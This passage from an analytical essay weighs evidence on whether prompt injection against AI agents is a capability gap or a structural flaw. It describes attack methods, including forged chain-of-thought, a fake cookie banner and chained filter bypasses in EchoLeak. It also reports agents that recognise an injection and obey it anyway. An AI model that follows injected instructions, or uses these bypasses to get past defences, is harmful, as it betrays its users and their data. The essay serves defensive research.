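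Computer use is harder still, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a browser that was already open. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence, the agent completed 31 on the first attempt with the defence and 62 within five attempts. The second figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens with the defence as without it.

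An injection could no longer add actions to the plan, but it could still influence which of the planned actions the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing cookie banners. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here, since a click may log the user in or delete a file depending on where it lands. But Foerster and colleagues found that task success depended mainly on how well the planning model could reason. Greater capability may therefore reduce how much performance an agent loses under this kind of structural defence, even if it never makes the defence unnecessary.

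In the earlier example, suppose that the agent attempts 20 tasks a day, that each completed task is worth $2, and that CaMeL prevents all losses from injections. A fall in the completion rate from 84% to 77% would cost 20 × 0.07 × $2 = $2.80 a day, and a fall from 86.0% to 42.5% would cost $17.40. For the original model, which loses $10 a day to injections, CaMeL would be worthwhile only at the lower cost. For the better model in the same job, it would not be worthwhile at either cost. It would be worthwhile at both if the better model were in its most trusted role, where it loses $100 a day.

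### Guarantees or tolerable losses

Many security engineers would reject this kind of calculation. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Eric Bohec of the security company Nomios similarly told Clubic that injection is a technical flaw nobody will be able to fix once and for all. On this view, a designer should decide what an agent must never do and enforce that with ordinary code.

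People who expect better judgment to make the problem small would rather keep the agent useful. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist injections, scan what the models read, block suspicious actions and ask the user about the most serious ones. If the model follows 1% of injections, a scanner misses 10% and a check on actions misses 10%, one injection in 10,000 gets through, as long as the failures are independent.

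EchoLeak shows why that condition matters. Each of Microsoft's three defences would have stopped many attacks, but the researchers found a way past each one and combined the bypasses in a single email. Extra layers still help, because each takes work to defeat and some attackers will give up. But multiplying the layers' separate failure rates gives the chance that a careless attack succeeds, and a careful attack is much more likely to succeed.

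Du and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity, try to make risk management more rigorous. Their system, RATION, gives each task a risk budget. It takes firm limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend, and blocks any action that breaks them. It also sets a threshold for the number of actions, based on the level that 95% of past runs of similar tasks stayed within. If the agent exceeds the threshold, RATION pauses it and tells it to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. This can catch harm that builds up from permitted actions, as when an injection makes an agent restart a service so often that nobody can use it.

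On AgentDojo, RATION did better than CaMeL both at stopping attacks, which almost never succeeded, and at completing tasks when nobody was attacking, where it scored 83.6%. On a harder benchmark called DTap, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, which is still too high to count as a guarantee. CaMeL reduced the rate only to 28.4%, perhaps because its policies did not suit those environments, so a design that offers guarantees in principle can give poor protection in practice. When attackers adapted to RATION in one part of DTap, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the originals cut the rate to 1.2%.

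Supporters of managed risk often compare prompt injection to card fraud. Banks don't prevent all fraud, but they limit each transaction, watch for unusual spending and treat the remaining losses as a cost of business. The comparison works best for an agent that makes small purchases, since the largest loss is known and a bank can often reverse a payment. It fits poorly when an agent reads medical records or unreleased financial results, because nobody can take back a leaked document and the loss may have no obvious upper limit. Spending caps and approved recipients reduce the possible loss for some agents, so even someone willing to accept a small failure rate has reason to want a few firm limits.

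Customers also tolerate card fraud because banks usually refund them. An agent's developer can average its losses over a million users, but a user whose savings disappear bears the whole loss. Unless developers or insurers agree to cover such losses, the people who decide what failure rate is acceptable will often not bear the cost of failures.

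## Evidence that would tell a capability deficit from a structural flaw

An attack success rate that keeps falling but hasn't reached zero fits both views. It may be on its way to a negligible level, or it may be approaching a floor. Suppose that each generation of models leaves a fixed share *k* of the gap between the current rate and a floor *f*. After *g* generations, the rate is

*r*(*g*) = *f* + (*r*(0) − *f*) × *k*^*g*.

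In Anthropic's coding test without safeguards, injections succeeded 7.03% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5. These two figures fit a decline toward zero and a decline toward a floor of 0.5% equally well. The forecast for the next model is about 0.045% without a floor and 0.50% with one, or about four successes versus about 40 in the test's 8,000 attempts. That difference would be easy to detect, but the comparison works only if the attacker stays equally strong, and developers keep replacing their attackers with better ones.

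### Six tests

Experiments that change one thing at a time could do more to settle the question. Much of the newer evidence comes from two studies of open models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. *Readable Before Actionable* traces how models separate instructions from data. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine whether agents register an injection before they act.

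| Test | Capability deficit predicts | Structural flaw predicts | Best result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change model size, keep the training recipe | Success falls as models grow | Success stays level or rises | In *Readable Before Actionable*, success rose from 32.1% to 47.0% between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion | Small models and fixed attacks |
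| Change injection training, keep the model | Success falls even for adaptive attackers | Success falls only for familiar attacks | He and colleagues cut adaptive success against gpt-oss-20b from 92.5% to 10.0% of tasks | The attackers ran on models of 4 billion parameters |
| Raise the attacker's budget | Success levels off in a small share of scenarios | Success keeps climbing | Dziemian and colleagues saw no plateau | A few hundred attempts per scenario against the strongest model |
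| Present the same words from the user and from a tool | The model obeys only the user | The model obeys both | Ye and colleagues found that writing style outweighed the tool tag inside four models | No model above 120 billion parameters |
| Try an attack type absent from training | Success stays low | Success jumps | Ye and colleagues raised success from 0–2% on most models to 56–70% | One new attack type, on models that developers have since replaced |
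| Look inside a model that obeys | It failed to recognise the injection | It has no reliable internal distinction, or has one that training can't connect to action | Dong and colleagues found 298 of 634 turns in which the model noted the risk and didn't act on it | One model of 8 billion parameters, in difficult settings |

### Larger models from the same family

Correlations across different companies' models can't isolate the effect of size, because each company also trains its models differently. Models of different sizes within one family probably share most of their training recipe. *Readable Before Actionable* tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on 480 synthetic prompts, which combined 40 planted instructions, six ways of framing them and two versions of the harmless data. It also included a Llama model for comparison.

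| Model | Correct on ordinary prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 27.1% |

Some attacks on the smallest model probably failed because it couldn't carry out the instructions. That can't explain why the 7-billion-parameter model obeyed attacks about ten percentage points more often than the 3-billion-parameter model, since both answered every ordinary prompt correctly. The drop at 14 billion parameters is small enough to be chance, and the researchers had also compressed that model's weights to fit it on one graphics card. So the scan gives no sign that larger models resist attacks better, although it doesn't establish that they are more vulnerable.

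Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen are nearly the same size and did equally well on ordinary prompts, yet the attack success rate against Llama was 20 points lower. That gap is larger than the gap between any two sizes of Qwen. It could plausibly come from differences in training or in the format in which each model receives its messages.

Dong and colleagues ran a larger comparison on a newer model family, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. They tested three sizes on the AgentDojo benchmark, with more than 38,000 attacked runs for each. They also tried two simple reminders, a warning in the system prompt and a reminder attached to everything a tool returned, on eight of the hardest combinations of task, system prompt and attack.

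| Qwen3.5 size | All settings | Hard settings | Hard settings, warning in system prompt | Hard settings, reminder with each tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 9 billion | 13.0% | 43.2% | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| 27 billion | 12.3% | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The smallest model looks safest by default, but it completed only 55.1% of its users' tasks when under attack, compared with 87.0% and 85.2% for the larger two. Tripling the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters made little difference across all settings. But a warning in the system prompt cut the largest model's rate in the hard settings by 90%, and the middle model's by only 28%. Neither reminder helped the smallest model.

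This is some of the best evidence from a controlled comparison for the capability-deficit view. The larger model was much better at telling the attacker's instructions from the user's when prompted to do so. But size alone did little to make the model attempt this, which supports the structural view. Both reminders were tested against fixed attacks, so a determined attacker might have found a way past them.

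Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models ranked by relevance. One kind of attack generally worked better on larger models in both the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, while the other showed no steady pattern in Qwen-3. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages and found the opposite tendency, with small models following 4.2% of them, large models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models 0.6%. However, these groups mix developers, and some low rates only reflect models that failed to produce a usable answer.

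Both Qwen scans also stop far short of the largest models, so they could not have detected resistance that appears only at very large sizes. Dong and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as the largest Qwen3.5 in their study. The attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 only 1.5% of the time, but the rate for Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was 2.8%.

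### Attacks that training never covered

Meta's SecAlign training failed almost completely when attackers adapted, whereas the more varied training that He and colleagues used held up much better. It is still unclear whether a well-trained model has learned whose instructions to follow or only a longer list of tricks. Testing it on a kind of attack absent from its training would help answer that.

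Ye and colleagues built such an attack, called CoT Forgery. They had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style to justify the attacker's command, then added it to the web page in their test with the file of secrets. Ordinary injections had mostly failed in that test, but those with the forged reasoning succeeded 56–70% of the time.

In jailbreak tests of the same method, the plausibility of the forged reasoning made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as that the user could have help making cocaine because of a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it so that it no longer resembled the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently accepted the text because of how it sounded, whether or not it made sense.

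This strongly suggests that those models' near-perfect scores came from familiarity with ordinary injections. But developers can make models familiar with a new trick too. The Fake Chain-of-Thought technique, which sounds similar, worked far less often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against GPT-5.1.

Repeating the experiment with each generation of models would be more informative than either result alone. Outsiders could invent several new kinds of attack each time and keep them secret until the models are released. If models are learning a general rule, the attacks' initial success rate should fall from one generation to the next. If it stays near 60% and drops only after developers train on each new attack, the models are memorising.

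### The same words from a user and from a tool

A secure agent would carry out a command from its user and ignore the same command in a web page, unless the user had asked it to follow that page. *Readable Before Actionable* tested whether models represent this difference internally. One pair of user prompts presented the same calculation as an instruction ("Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76") and as data ("Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76").

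The researchers wrote 1,440 such prompts and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases. To stop the probe relying on quotation marks, they put them mostly in one case during training and mostly in the other during testing. The probe still scored 0.924 for Qwen and 0.918 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. This counts against the strongest form of the architectural claim, that models have no distinction between instructions and data at all.

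However, the whole prompt came from the user, who also said what to do with the calculation. An attacker on a web page has an incentive to blur the distinction, and in the tests by Ye and colleagues, text that merely sounded like a user's blurred it. The two results are compatible if models can separate instructions from data unless the data imitates a user.

Evidence from behaviour is less direct. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed legitimate instructions about how to carry out a task in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output. Models followed them 26% of the time when they came from a tool and 55% of the time otherwise, so they gave the source some weight, but far less than security requires. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) showed models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, attributing the same answers to either a tool or the user. All nine models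 accepted the answers more often when they were attributed to the tool. Trusting the tool more may be sensible for arithmetic, but the models were responding to the source named in the text, which an attacker can invent.

None of these experiments has all three features needed to test the disputed question: commands an attacker might want, identical words in both positions, and versions that imitate the user.

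### Where an injection becomes readable and where it takes effect

A model processes text through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B), each of which revises the numbers that represent every token. In an easier version of the test with instructions and data, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B made no errors from layer 4 onward. *Readable Before Actionable* then looked for the layers at which changing the information the probe read would change what the model did.

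The researchers used 100 pairs of requests, in which one request needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. While the model processed one request, they overwrote its internal state with the state from the other, but only along the direction that separates instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while overwriting everything except that direction changed it in 4–7%.

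So the information was readable well before editing it had much effect. That doesn't prove the model normally uses it at layer 18 to choose a tool. When the researchers adjusted the same direction during AgentDojo attacks, the attack success rate fell only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Adjusting a different direction, calculated by comparing runs where the model obeyed with runs where it resisted, reduced the rate to 21.2%. On Llama, a fixed direction gave no protection against adaptive attacks (26.3% before and 27.4% after).

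Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar order in five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with attacks that the user typed. They replaced a model's internal state with its average state from runs where it had resisted the attack. In their main tests, this had little effect in the early layers, but in the final third of the network it stopped the model from obeying the attack in 77–92% of cases. On more varied prompts the figure fell to about 12%, and the effect was much weaker in agents and reasoning models.

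Their results are a reason to use the word "recognise" carefully. In the model they studied most closely, a first-layer probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy. But when they disguised the attacks by swapping letters for similar-looking digits, a detector at that layer caught only 13.3% of them, because the layer had mostly responded to familiar wording. A detector at layer 24 caught them all.

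### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Dong and colleagues looked for evidence that agents recognize injections. They read each model's internal state after a tool returned its result and before the model began to write, then trained a probe to predict from that state whether the result contained an injection. On tasks, system prompts and attacks absent from its training data, the probe scored between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

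The signal that probes detect was still present when attacks worked. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a language model rewrote injections until they succeeded, and the existing probes detected these with scores of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4. However, the rewriting aimed to fool the agents, not the probes, and the paper notes that an attacker who knows about a probe can optimise text to look harmless to it.

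The agents' written reasoning shows the problem more plainly. Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 then judged the model's reasoning and next action:

- In 196 turns (30.9%), the reasoning never considered the risk.
- In 298 turns (47.0%), it recognised the risk but the model did not respond safely.
- In 140 turns (22.1%), the model recognised the risk and acted safely.

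The model therefore failed to act safely in 68% of the turns in which its reasoning had recognised the risk. These turns came from the most vulnerable of the eight models in some of the hardest settings, and the figure depends on one language model's judgment. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also reports that some models warned their users about an injection and followed it anyway.

Changing how a model's reasoning began often prevented this. Whenever the probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues' software started the reasoning with a short statement that the tool's text was untrusted and that the agent must not carry out tasks from it. In the hard settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B, without changing either model's weights. The larger model completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks (89.7%, down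 from 92.4%).

A few failures remained. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris open on Sundays. The agent began its reasoning with the warning and chose a suitable restaurant. It then emailed a stranger, following the injected instruction.

If models do recognise injections and still obey them, simple versions of both views are wrong. It would be a mistake to claim that the architecture gives models no way to tell an injection from other text, or that a more capable model will necessarily act on its better understanding. Developers would then mainly need to train models to use what they already detect, which could bring quick progress. Dong and colleagues found the signal even in two models that had only been through pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, so later training would not have to create it. Software could also use the signal to block an action,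 although that would not improve the model's judgment.

A probe may, however, be detecting something less than recognition. Dong and colleagues checked which of 128 statements best matched what each probe detected. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. Noticing a directive is much easier than knowing that the user never authorised it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which also contains an injected request to redirect a regular payment. An agent that noticed only directives would have no reason to treat the injected request differently from the landlord's instructions.

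A trace of an injection in a model's internal state can also be a sign that the model is obeying it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used injections that made Google's Gemma-3 leave findings out of medical answers. A second model saw signs of the injection in 49 of 50 cases when it read Gemma's internal state translated into words, but in only two when it read the answers. These signs included the reassuring manner that the injection had imposed, which Gemma would show whether or not it had recognised an attack.

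Ye and colleagues' account, in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for its user's, could therefore still explain many successful attacks. To compare the explanations, researchers could give the agent a file containing the same directive in two conditions, one where the user has permitted it to follow the directive and one where the user has not. If a probe distinguished the two conditions even in runs where the agent obeyed the unauthorised directive, this would show that the model recognised the directive as unauthorised but followed it anyway.

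### Results that should change each side's mind

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but setting one beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The tests should pit a model without safeguards against attackers who have the best tools of the day. They should also leave out cases like the forged invoice message, which even perfect judgment couldn't settle.

People who expect a floor that matters should give up that prediction if two successive generations of models met these conditions:

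- Attackers make 10,000 attempts in each of 100 varied scenarios and succeed in at most one scenario. That is a million attempts, fewer than people made in Gray Swan's 2025 competition. Against Opus 5 in coding, 200 attempts per scenario were enough to succeed in 13 of 40.
- New kinds of attack succeed less than 1% of the time at first contact, compared with 56–70% for forged reasoning.
- Within a family that shares one training recipe, each tenfold increase in size at least halves the success rate of adaptive attackers. In the Qwen-2.5 scan, a fourteenfold increase from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate of fixed attacks by almost half.

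Even these results wouldn't prove that no injection works, but the moderate capability-deficit view doesn't claim that.

People who expect the problem to become negligible should change their minds if three more generations, from a developer that keeps training against injections, became clearly more capable and any of the following still held:

- A skilled attacker needs fewer than about 25 attempts per success in the weakest scenario. The figure for Opus 5 in computer use was about 13, so this would mean that the cost of attacking the weakest point had not even doubled.
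- New kinds of attack still succeed more than half the time at first contact, however quickly developers train against them afterwards.
- Models that recognise an injection in their reasoning still fail to act safely more than 10% of the time, after training meant to correct exactly that. The figure for Qwen3-8B was 68%, but nobody had trained it specifically to close the gap.
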